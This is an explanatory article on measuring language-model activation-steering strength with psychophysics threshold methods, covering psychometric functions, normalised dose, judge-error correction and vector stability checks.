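# Measuring How Language Models Respond to Steering Strength with Threshold Methods from Psychophysics

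## What steering strength and a dose-response curve are

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. While the model computes its next word, the experimenter adds a fixed vector, called the steering vector, to the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers passed from one stage of the computation to the next. The steering strength is a multiplier that sets how much of the vector is added. At low strength the output hardly changes. At higher strength the intended behaviour appears, and beyond that the text becomes incoherent. Measuring the strengths at which these changes happen is very similar to a problem studied since the nineteenth century in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates the intensity of a stimulus to what a person perceives.

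### Adding a vector to the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, which is 1,600 numbers long in the older model GPT-2-XL. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from them and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Because each layer adds to the stream, a vector that an experimenter adds at a middle layer stays in the sum, and every later layer computes from the altered version.

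In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made such a vector from the words "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on each word, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. When they added the difference to the model's activations, it continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

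A single pair of prompts also picks up whatever else distinguishes those two words. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over many pairs. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question twice, ending once in the answer letter that matches the behaviour and once in the other letter. The result is a difference-of-means vector:

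v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation over the examples that show the behaviour, and μ₋ is the average over the examples that show its opposite or simply lack it. Steering then replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h + αv

where α is the steering strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse this form mathematically and test it on eleven language models.

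To steer formality, for example, an experimenter might collect a few hundred sentences, each in a formal and a casual version. Both versions cover the same topics, so subtracting the casual activations from the formal ones mostly cancels the topics and leaves roughly the direction from casual to formal. A positive α pushes the output towards formal language, and a negative α pushes it towards slang.

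### Too little and too much

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) did this with Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*. They added their vectors to the outputs of the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) instead of the residual stream, but the arithmetic is the same. The table shows how the model's responses to the request "Ask if they wanna go somewhere with you." begin. The last column shows how much higher perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was than in a run that used worked examples in the prompt instead of steering.

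| Steering strength | Opening of the output | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Wanna go get ice cream? Or sumthin? | 267 |
| 0 | I'd be happy to ask them, but I can't make that decision | not given |
| 0.5 | I would be pleased to inquire as to whether they have | 20 |
| 1 | I would suggest that you approach the individuals in question | 37 |
| 2 | It is inadvisable for an individual to make such a presumption | 55 |
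| 3 | Upon having ascertutively ascerted ascertained the disposition | 215 |
| 4 | Upon having having having having having having the occasion | 1,751 |

The unsteered output is already fairly polite, so formality starts above zero. By strength 3 the model produces non-words, and by strength 4 it repeats one word.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain the collapse with a proof. A transformer rescales its final vector to a standard length before it computes the next-token probabilities. Once αv is far longer than the original activation, the rescaled sum of the two points almost entirely along the steering vector, so the same few tokens get the highest probabilities whatever the prompt was. The string of "having" looks like an early form of this, although the proof covers steering the residual stream, not attention heads.

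Other groups found a similar upper limit. Panickssery and colleagues restricted their range of multipliers after larger ones degraded open-ended answers, as rated by both GPT-4 and human readers. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) also steered formality, but they built their vector from a handful of slang-related features in the model's activations and reversed the sign, so that positive strengths make text more informal. In six languages not used to build the vector, mean formality on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.548 at α = −150 to 0.245 at α = 100. Perplexity rose sharply beyond 100. A strength of 100 was tolerable in that study, but a strength of 4 ruined the output in Scalena and colleagues' work, because α multiplies vectors of different lengths in different models. Comparisons need a common unit, such as the normalised dose, which is the length of the added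 vector divided by the typical length of the activation it is added to.

A dose-response curve plots an outcome against the dose, in whatever unit the dose is measured. The outcome can be a rate, such as the share of outputs that count as formal, or a level, such as the average formality score.

### Thresholds in psychophysics

Ernst Heinrich Weber and Gustav Fechner, working in Leipzig, wanted to know the weakest stimulus a person can notice, or the smallest difference between two weights that a hand can feel. In experiments, the same listener hears the same faint tone on some trials and misses it on others. The share of "yes" answers rises gradually as the tone gets louder, so there is no sharp boundary between tones the listener can and cannot hear. Later in the nineteenth century, Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow ran a randomised experiment with weights and concluded that the response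 curve is continuous and that no difference is too small to influence judgement.

A threshold in psychophysics is therefore a point on a probability curve, the intensity at which an observer detects the stimulus on a set proportion of trials, often 50%. The proportion is a convention, and nothing special happens to the observer at that intensity.

Steering has the same difficulty. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports hardly any effect at low strengths and nonsense or repetition at high ones. It defines the threshold as the strength at which a language model judge gives first attempts an average score of 30 out of 100. But the individual scores form two clusters, because most responses either stay on topic or derail completely, and hardly any response scores near 30. If, to invent some numbers, an on-topic response scores 90 and a derailed one scores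 5, an average of 30 means that about 71% of responses have derailed. The threshold therefore corresponds to a particular mix of on-topic and derailed responses, much as a listener's threshold corresponds to a particular mix of hearing and not hearing.

### The psychometric function

Psychophysicists describe the whole curve with one formula. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, a standard paper of 2001 on fitting such curves, give it in this form, with other letters for the last two parameters:

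Ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; m, s)

For steering, x is the dose, Ψ(x) is the probability that an output shows the behaviour, and F is an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. A common choice for F is the logistic function:

F(x; m, s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x − m)))

The parameter γ is the baseline rate, the share of outputs that count as showing the behaviour at zero dose. Prins and Kingdom (2018) explain in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research* that in a yes/no detection task, γ is the observer's false-alarm rate. In a forced-choice task with two options, it is 0.5, because an observer who perceives nothing has to guess. Human baselines in yes/no tasks tend to be small. For example, *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, an eye study that fits the same logistic form, caps γ at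 0.05.

In steering experiments, the experimenter has to measure how often the model shows the behaviour without steering. Scalena and colleagues found that unsteered Mistral gave unsafe answers to about 20% of their provocative questions. Even on two-option questions, the baseline need not be 0.5, because the model is not guessing. On the two-option questions of Panickssery and colleagues, unsteered Llama 2 13B Chat gave the answer that matched the behaviour an average probability of 0.22 for coordinating with other AIs and 0.78 for refusing requests.

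Unlike the brightness of a light, a steering dose can be negative. A multiplier of −1 lowered the refusal figure from 0.78 to 0.56. Strictly, γ is the lower limit that the curve approaches, and the value at zero dose is slightly higher. The difference is negligible when the midpoint is well above zero, but it matters once the data include negative doses.

The lapse rate λ is how far the upper limit falls short of 100%. People sometimes blink or press the wrong button, however bright the stimulus. Wichmann and Hill give an example with six blocks of 50 trials in which the observer misses one trial at the strongest stimulus. That miss cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if the analyst fixes λ at zero, but the slope is 1.062 if λ is allowed to vary.

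In steering, the counterpart of a blink is a high-dose output in which the judge does not find the behaviour, perhaps because the model refused or the text is garbled. Wichmann and Hill cap λ at 0.06 and treat a true value above that as a sign that the observer needs encouragement or replacement. Steered models can far exceed this cap. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) reports that the share of parseable answers fell to 72% and 77% at the strongest dose of steering meant to induce gratitude or a sense of lacking control. These failures also become more common as the dose rises, so the formula cannot describe them accurately with λ, which is constant for the whole curve.

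The remaining parameters are the midpoint m, the dose at which F reaches one half, and the steepness s. For example, if the dose is in units of α and we use the invented values γ = 0.10, λ = 0.04, m = 2 and s = 3, the behaviour appears in about 10% of outputs at zero dose, 14% at dose 1, 53% at dose 2 and 92% at dose 3.

The threshold is the dose at which the fitted curve reaches a stated response level. Solving the formula for a level p gives

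x_p = m + (1/s) ln[(p − γ) / (1 − λ − p)]

In the invented example, the threshold is 1.95 for a level of 50% and 2.38 for a level of 75%. Wichmann and Hill's default is the point where F is one half, which gives exactly 2. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without its level. Some levels may not lie on the curve. If the baseline rate is 78%, no positive dose of a vector that promotes the behaviour will bring the rate to 50%, so the experimenter must choose a higher level or use the halfway point of F.

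The slope is how fast the probability rises near the threshold. At the midpoint it equals (1 − γ − λ)s/4, or 0.645 per unit of α in the example, so an extra 0.1 of steering strength adds about six percentage points. Two vectors can have the same threshold but very different slopes. A small error in the dose switches the behaviour on or off when the curve is steep, while a shallow curve means the model produces a mixture of outputs over a wide range of doses. This assumes the curve is S-shaped, which needs to be tested for a steered model.

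### A language model as the observer

The formula was made for people, and models differ from people in ways that mostly help. Prins and Kingdom name two assumptions behind it. The probability of a response depends only on the stimulus (independence), and it does not drift during the session (stability). People violate both. An observer who has answered "left" five times in a row becomes reluctant to do so again, and a bored observer becomes careless. Carry-over from earlier trials can even look like lapsing, according to *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, which draws on rats and simulated decisions.

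If the experimenter starts every trial with an empty context, the model has no such history, so independence and stability hold by construction for repeated runs of one prompt. Different prompts, however, may have different curves, because in the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the context. A curve that pools many prompts is then an average of their curves, and it can be shallower than any of them.

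Trials on a model are also quick to run, and many can run at once. Wichmann and Hill's example uses 300 trials in total, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 384 completions at each strength, 32 for each of 12 prompts. Psychophysicists invented adaptive procedures, which choose each stimulus based on the answers so far, mainly because they had too few trials. With a model, it is often practical to use a fixed grid of doses and test each one many times.

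The largest difference from psychophysics is that an experimenter can read a model's response probabilities directly when its answer is a single token, such as a letter or a rating. A psychophysicist has to estimate the probability from a person's yes-or-no answers. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reads the probability of each rating on questionnaire items at seven steering strengths from −2 to 2, and weights the ratings by these probabilities to get an expected score. Computing the score this way removes sampling error for a given prompt.

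Reading a token's probability directly also reveals changes that sampling would miss, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out for low-probability behaviours. Suppose steering raises the chance of an answer from 0.1% to 1%. That is a tenfold increase, yet 50 samples at the higher dose would contain no instance of the answer about 60% of the time. This method doesn't work for longer outputs, because the probability that a paragraph is formal can't be read from any single token. The experimenter must instead sample paragraphs, have a judge label them, and count the yeses and noes.

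### What a measurement should deliver

A useful measurement of steering strength gives the threshold at a stated level, the slope at that point, the side-effect onset, and an interval for each. The side-effect onset is the lowest dose at which a stated measure of quality or capability falls by more than a stated tolerance. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that prediction error grows with the square of α around zero, so every dose does some damage in that model and an onset defined without a tolerance would be meaningless.

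The onset of incoherence must be measured separately because the behaviour score can stay high while the text breaks down. When Scalena and colleagues steered Mistral towards Italian at strength 4, the model produced nonsense made of Italian words, which their language detector still labelled Italian.

The working range is the set of doses between the threshold and the side-effect onset, where the vector produces the behaviour with tolerable side effects. Judging whether a vector has a working range requires the intervals around both estimates as well as the estimates themselves. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function II*, make the general point that even when a curve fits well, an estimate of variability is needed to tell whether two conditions differ. In an invented example, the threshold is 2.0, with an interval from 1.7 to 2.3, and the side-effect onset is 2.5, with an interval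 from 2.1 to 2.9. The estimates suggest a working range half a unit wide, but the intervals overlap, so side effects may begin before the behaviour reaches its threshold.

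## Choosing the dose scale, the outcome and the vector to test

Before running any trials, an experimenter should choose a unit for the horizontal axis of the dose-response curve and an outcome for the vertical axis, and should check the steering vector. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later. A badly chosen unit can make large models look easier to steer than small ones, and a faulty vector can make a steerable model look unresponsive.

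### Why raw coefficients do not compare

The effect of a given α depends on the lengths of both the activation and the vector. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that residual-stream activations at one layer of each model had an average length of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. They added vectors of length 1, so they used coefficients up to 1,000 for Qwen and up to 10 for Llama.

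Activation length also varies between layers of a single model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a length of about 75 at layer 22 of a two-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24. Steering vectors vary in length too, usually even between two behaviours at the same layer, because a difference-of-means vector is longer when the two sets of examples lie farther apart. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) steered four models on seven behaviours and rescaled the seven vectors at each layer to their average length before applying any coefficient.

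Ignoring these differences can produce a false finding. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. With the same raw coefficient in every model, the effect grew steadily with model size, suggesting that larger models were easier to steer. But the models had received different doses, because the added vector was between 12% and 27% as long as the activation, with no regular relation to model size. When Wu and colleagues set each dose as a fraction of activation length, and chose the layer and strength on a separate set of concepts, the trend was no longer significant, although their interval still includes a moderate rise with size. The false trend depended on the raw unit, the outcome measure and the use of one fixed layer and strength, and correcting any one of these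 choices removed it.

### Normalised dose

In symbols, the normalised dose is

d = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and ‖h‖ is the typical length of the activations. If α is negative, d is negative too. Suppose α = 4 and ‖v‖ = 5, so the added vector has length 20. The same coefficient then gives a normalised dose of 0.20 where activations have a typical length of 100, and 0.05 where the typical length is 400.

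The typical activation length depends on which tokens are averaged. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's figure of 1,577 for Qwen covers the prompt tokens, including the chat template markers. The average over generated tokens is only about 840, so a coefficient of 1,000 is a dose of 0.63 on the first average and 1.19 on the second. The first token of a prompt is a particular problem. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that, in Llama and Qwen models, the length of its activation follows a different distribution from the rest. The safest reference is the average length of unsteered activations at the positions the experimenter will steer, with those positions stated.

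Another option is to scale the addition separately for each token. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies a vector of length 1 by a chosen fraction of the current activation's length, so every token gets the same normalised dose. If the experimenter adds a fixed vector, short activations get a larger normalised dose than long ones, and d describes only the average. Both methods are usable, but a single curve should not mix them.

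*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) argues against using activation length as the unit. In the model it steers, activations at the chosen layers have average lengths of roughly 244 to 391, while the vectors separating emotional from neutral examples have lengths of 33 to 59. A dose of one full activation length (d = 1) would push the model about seven times further than any contrast in the data, and the output would degenerate. This is a good reason to start below d = 1, but a weaker reason to abandon the scale, because an experimenter can test small fractions. The ratio ‖v‖/‖h‖ is worth reporting because it gives the normalised dose that matches the natural difference between the two sets of examples (about 0.14 here).

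Equal normalised doses can have different effects. In the blog post *Same recipe, different curves*, bamdad found that steering for formality worked best at a normalised dose of about 0.055 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.197 in Llama-3.1-8B. Because both doses are in the same unit, the gap can be read as a difference between the two models and their vectors rather than an effect of scale.

### Angle and length

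Adding a vector turns the activation and changes its length. If v is perpendicular to h, a dose of d turns the activation by arctan(d) and makes it √(1 + d²) times as long. For example, a dose of 0.20 turns it by about 11 degrees and lengthens it by 2%.

| Normalised dose (perpendicular) | Turn | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3° | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 11° | 2% |
| 0.50 | 27° | 12% |
| 1.00 | 45° | 41% |
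| 2.00 | 63° | 124% |

The general case uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If h starts with a cosine of c to the steering vector, steering multiplies its length by √(1 + 2cd + d²), and its new cosine is (c + d) divided by that factor. If h already points along v, a positive dose only makes it longer.

The perpendicular case is a good approximation because unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's measurements are consistent with it. A coefficient of −1,000 made Qwen's activations 1.57 times as long and turned them about 50 degrees from their original direction (a cosine of 0.64). A perpendicular addition that makes an activation 1.57 times as long also turns it by about 50 degrees.

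Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether steering works by turning the activation or by changing its length, using seven models and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They first trained linear classifiers to detect the concept from the activations. Classifiers trained on only the direction did almost as well as those trained on the whole activation, while those trained on only the length did little better than chance.

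Next they compared two ways of steering to the same final direction. One added the vector and left the activation longer, and the other rotated the activation and kept its original length. When the change in direction was large, rotation damaged the text much more. They then held the final cosine to the steering vector at 0.7 and made the activation 20% longer than the original. Perplexity fell by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the target behaviour moved by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. So the change in direction seems to produce the behaviour, and the length affects fluency. This does not hold for every method, though, since shrinking the activation back to its original length after an ordinary fixed addition made little difference. They also steered at only one depth in each model.

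If the activation starts perpendicular to the steering vector, a cosine of 0.7 between them after steering corresponds to a normalised dose d of about 0.98. At a dose of 0.20, the activation's length has barely changed, so d alone describes the intervention adequately. Experiments with doses approaching 1 should also report the average turn and the average change in length.

### Layer, token positions and sign

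The best layer depends on the model and the behaviour. Raj chose a layer for each behaviour by testing which one allowed the largest shifts in both directions. The chosen layers were between 11 and 16 in two Llama models and Mistral 7B, which each have 32 layers, but between 17 and 19 in Qwen2.5 7B, which has only 28. Wu and colleagues steered towards concepts rather than behaviours and found the best layer at about 80% of the model's depth.

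Picking the layer with the largest effect and then measuring the curve on the same prompts would exaggerate the effect, because that layer looked best partly by luck. Raj avoided this by using separate questions for the choice and the final test. The probability of the behaviour shifted by an average of 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second, so the selection caused almost no exaggeration.

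The dose also depends on how many token positions are steered. A normalised dose of 0.20 at one position is a much smaller intervention than 0.20 at five hundred. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer every position of the prompt in their main experiments and mention steering only the last token as an alternative. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steer every prompt token and every generated token. Raj steers from the start of the answer. The number of layers matters too, because some methods add vectors at several layers in one pass. *CircuitSteer* (2026) does this to stop later layers from compensating for the change. The dose at a single layer would understate what such a method does.

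Negative doses need their own measurements because their effects often don't mirror those of positive doses. Raj had a language model score free-text answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behaviour, without telling it which answers came from steered models. The table shows the average scores over four models.

| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
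| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy goes down with negative steering and up with positive steering. Hallucination rises both ways.

Psychophysicists often put intensity on a logarithmic scale, such as decibels for sound, because perception depends more on ratios than on differences. But zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm, so a logarithmic dose scale can't include the unsteered model or negative doses. An experimenter who expects ratios to matter can space the positive doses by ratio (0.025, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40) and test zero as a separate condition. The choice of scale also affects the fitted curve. With ln d in place of x, the logistic function becomes 1 / (1 + (m/d)^s), where m is now the dose at the midpoint. This function approaches 0 as the dose approaches 0, so the baseline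 rate γ equals the unsteered rate, whereas on a linear scale the two are only approximately equal.

### Which outcome to record

The outcome that takes the least compute to measure is the log-odds of one answer token against another. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token before converting the scores to probabilities. If z₊ is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and z₋ is the logit of the other answer, the log-odds are z₊ − z₋, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. A value of 0 means the two answers are equally likely.

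*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) computes two outcomes from the same logits: the average logit difference between the behaviour's answer and the other answer, and the share of questions on which the behaviour's answer has the higher logit. Steering can change one without changing the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering moves the log-odds on every question from −3 to −1. The probability of the behaviour's answer rises from 5% to 27%, but the other answer still has the higher logit on every question, so the share stays at zero. The average difference does increase, but a few questions with very large shifts can dominate it.

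Longer outputs need a judge, which is a language model or classifier that labels the text. If the labels are yes or no, a psychometric function can be fitted to them directly. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) adds a third label for corrupted text, and its judge matched a human annotator on 94% of outputs. The third label is useful at high doses, where "no" would not distinguish an ordinary answer from a garbled one.

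Graded scores keep more detail than yes/no labels but are harder to interpret. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) cites results from AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, in which five people rated steered text on a three-level scale. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with each other and at 0.58 with the judge's. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but that agreement was only moderate. A graded average can also hide two separate clusters of outputs, like the average score of 30 in the previous section. An experimenter who wants a threshold can convert scores to yes or no with a cutoff fixed before looking at the steered data.

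A vector can affect one of these outcomes without detectably affecting another. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested published vectors on two models, using A/B questions and then free text. The refusal vector had a large effect on the choice between A and B but no detectable effect in free text (−0.13 on the judges' scale, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector produced no increase on the A/B questions but a clear one in free text (+1.11, interval 0.57 to 1.75). Raj's scores above agree with these free-text results for both behaviours. A threshold measured on multiple-choice questions may therefore not apply to a chatbot. Log-odds are a quick way to find the range of doses worth testing, but a claim about what a model writes needs to be tested on judged text.

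### What counts as one trial

In each trial, the model gets one prompt at one dose, and its complete output gets one label. A psychometric function gives a probability, so something has to vary from trial to trial. Random token sampling can provide this variation, because the model can show the behaviour on one run and not on the next, even with the same prompt.

Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token, repeating a trial gives the same output, so running twelve prompts 32 times each would yield 12 trials per dose, not 384. The randomness then comes from the choice of prompts. Each prompt gives a yes or no at each dose, and the rate at that dose is the share of prompts that give a yes. The slope then describes how widely the prompts differ in the dose at which they switch.

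The judge can add its own randomness. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) ran a judge twice on the same 200 responses, with sampling turned off both times. The judge gave the same classification on 193 of them and the same stereotyping label on 188. The labels are worth saving along with the outputs, since rerunning the judge may not reproduce them.

### How judge errors distort the curve

A judge can count an output that lacks the behaviour (a false positive) or overlook one that has it (a miss). Let θ be the true rate of the behaviour, f the false-positive rate and u the miss rate. The judge says yes to a share 1 − u of the outputs that have the behaviour and to a share f of those that don't, so the expected observed rate is

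p = (1 − u)θ + f(1 − θ) = f + (1 − f − u)θ

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula in terms of the judge's accuracy on each kind of output. If the judge has a 5% false-positive rate and a 10% miss rate, the measured rate is p = 0.05 + 0.85θ, where θ is the true rate. True rates of 0%, 50% and 100% then give measured rates of 5%, 47.5% and 90%. This judge overstates true rates below one third and understates those above it.

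These errors raise the curve's baseline, lower its ceiling and multiply its slope by 0.85. They don't change the midpoint m or the steepness parameter s, because the same linear formula applies to every point, but they do shift thresholds set at a fixed percentage. The table uses the invented curve from the previous section (γ = 0.10, λ = 0.04, m = 2, s = 3), with doses in units of α.

| Response level | Threshold with a perfect judge | Threshold with 5% false positives and 10% misses |
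|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 2.38 | 2.56 |
| 90% | 2.86 | never reached |

The error is small near the middle of the curve but serious near the top. It also makes the fitted baseline and lapse rates reflect both the model and the judge.

The formula can be turned around to recover the true rate:

θ = (p − f) / (1 − f − u)

To use the correction, the experimenter must estimate f and u from outputs that people have also labelled. Lee and colleagues derive an interval that accounts for the uncertainty of those estimates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator is then close to zero and small errors in f and u cause large errors in θ.

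A judge with high overall accuracy can still be unreliable in one category. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 89% of its formality labels overall, but on only 55% in the "informal" category. Error rates may also change with the dose, since strongly steered text is stranger than ordinary text. If the judge misses the behaviour more often at high doses, the observed curve flattens or turns down while the behaviour is still present, and the midpoint moves. Human raters should therefore label a sample from several doses, including the highest.

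### Checking the vector first

All of this assumes that the vector represents the behaviour. A simple check is to extract it again from different random subsets of the examples and compute the cosine similarity between the results. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared vectors from small subsets with one from 500 pairs of examples, for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly inflated because the 500 pairs include the subsets. Comparing vectors from two halves with no pairs in common would be a stricter test. Behaviours that were easier to steer also tended to need fewer pairs.

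An unstable vector shifts the threshold. If only the vector's component along the right direction has an effect, a vector with a cosine of 0.64 to that direction needs a dose about 1.6 times as large (1/0.64) as a perfectly aligned one. With a cosine near zero, the response curve is flat.

bamdad ran into such a flat curve while steering Mistral-7B for formality. Positive doses did not raise formality above its unsteered level, and negative doses barely lowered it. The obvious conclusion was that Mistral resists this kind of steering. But when bamdad extracted the vector again from random subsets containing 70% of the examples, the cosines were −0.81, −0.29 and +0.69, an average of about −0.13. The vector pointed in a different direction each time and sometimes nearly reversed, even though any two such subsets of the 69 pairs have more than half their pairs in common. On the same model, at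 the same 70%, the sentiment vector had a cosine of 0.95 and did steer the output. The verbosity vector was stable too, at 0.93. The flat curve therefore came from the vector, and it is no evidence about whether Mistral can be steered for formality.

This small study by one author, published as a blog post, used one vector for each combination of model and concept and three random seeds for each point. Some details weaken its explanation. The unsteered model already scored 4.83 on a formality scale that ends at 5, so positive steering had almost no room to show an effect, regardless of the vector. bamdad also argues that more data would not have helped, but the figure for Qwen's formality vector rose from 0.64 to 0.97 when the subsets grew from 70% to 90% of the pairs, and the post gives no 90% figure for Mistral.

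The extraction software may be part of the cause. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences between paired examples vary most, instead of averaging them. A second post by bamdad, *Two bugs in repeng*, reports that the software starts this calculation from an unfixed random state, so identical examples can give different vectors, with cosines of 0.52 to 0.90 for weak concepts. A principal component also has no natural sign, so software has to assign one in a separate step, which could cause some of the reversals. But even without their signs, the Mistral cosines are 0.81, 0.29 and 0.69, and 0.29 is lower than any cosine the random state produced. Difference-of-means vectors avoid both problems because their calculation has no random step and their sign is fixed.

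A vector that passes the check may still be ineffective, or may be only one of several correct vectors. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared difference-of-means vectors with principal-component vectors for the same traits. The cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet nearly all the pairs had statistically equivalent effects on behaviour, although two vectors that both do nothing would also pass a test of equivalence. A low cosine is therefore strong evidence against a vector when the same method produced both versions, and much weaker evidence when the methods differ. If a stable vector still gives a flat curve, the experimenter can start to suspect that the model is the reason, after checking that the outcome measure could have changed.

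## What shape the curve takes

Once an experimenter has a stable vector and a dose scale, they must choose a function to describe the results. The psychometric function rises from a floor to a ceiling without ever falling, so it suits a steered model only over doses where the behaviour's rate does the same. Three theoretical analyses from 2026 give reasons to expect an S-shaped curve at moderate strengths, but they differ on what happens at higher strengths, and the experiments contain clear exceptions.

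### A proof for a simplified model

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove their results on single tokens and concepts for a model much simpler than a transformer, with no layers or attention. It stores one vector for each context (the text so far) and multiplies that vector by a matrix to get a logit for every next token. The vocabulary is divided into concepts that share no tokens, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. Each token has one probability after contexts from its own concept and a lower one after all others, and the model has learned these probabilities perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that real text mixes concepts.

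In this model, steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_α(z) = p₀(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p₀(z′) e^(αM(z′))

Here p₀(z) is the unsteered probability of token z. M(z) is the token's average log-probability after the contexts that show the concept, minus its average after the contrasting contexts. M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

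As steering strength increases, the probability of most single tokens rises and then falls. A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M of the model's current predictions. Steering keeps raising that average because it moves probability towards tokens with a high M. Once the average passes a token's own M, that token's probability starts to fall. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising, and off-target tokens peak earlier than target tokens.

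In the invented example below, the two words that express joy are "glad", with M = 1, and "ecstatic", with M = 2. All other tokens have M = 0.

| Steering strength | "glad" | "ecstatic" | Both words | Log-odds of both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 2% | 10% | −2.20 |
| 1 | 17% | 12% | 29% | −0.90 |
| 2 | 23% | 42% | 65% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 15% | 76% | 91% | 2.37 |
| 4 | 7% | 92% | 99% | 4.26 |

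The probability of "glad" falls after strength 2, although the probability of joy as a whole is still rising. An experimenter who tracked only that word would wrongly conclude that the steering had started to fail.

For the whole concept, let F be the total probability of its tokens. Its rate of change is

dF/dα = F(1 − F)(μ_in − μ_out)

where μ_in is the average M of the tokens inside the concept and μ_out the average outside it, both weighted by the steered probabilities. For the target concept the gap between them is always positive, so F always rises. Solving the equation gives

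ln[F / (1 − F)] = r + ν(α)

where r is the unsteered log-odds and ν(α) is the gap added up from 0 to α. The paper writes this curve with the function tanh, which is the logistic function stretched to run from −1 to 1. It is exactly logistic only if the gap is constant, so that ν is a straight line. In the example the log-odds rise by 1.30, 1.53, 1.75 and 1.89 in successive steps, so the curve is S-shaped but steeper near the top than a logistic function.

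The paper's other proof, which covers the collapse at extreme strengths, applies to real transformers. The later layers cannot prevent the collapse because each one rescales its input before using it. What each layer adds to the final vector therefore stays bounded while αv keeps growing.

As steering strength grows, the target concept's probability approaches 100% in the simplified model, which has no rescaling step. In a transformer, the output probabilities approach fixed values, and the target concept may be common or rare. The proof of an S-shaped curve therefore doesn't guarantee that a real model will stay at the ceiling after reaching it.

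### The test on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then steered eleven models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, towards twelve concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. At each steering strength, a judge model, Gemma 3 12B, labelled whether each of 384 completions contained the concept. Most of the curves were S-shaped. The main text states the prediction more confidently than the appendix, which describes it as "more often true than false". The researchers judged the shape by eye, without a statistical test of fit.

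The judge's instructions also make a high plateau easy to reach, because any word linked to the concept counts, even if the sentence makes no sense. A model that repeats "happiness" until the token limit would count as joyful every time, and the curve would stay at its ceiling even though the text had become incoherent.

The curves were less regular under several conditions. Steering at early layers was erratic, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and harder concepts such as lying gave messier curves than joy. At some layers and strengths, the most probable token was a full stop or a dash, so the output drifted into punctuation and the concept's rate no longer followed an S-shaped curve.

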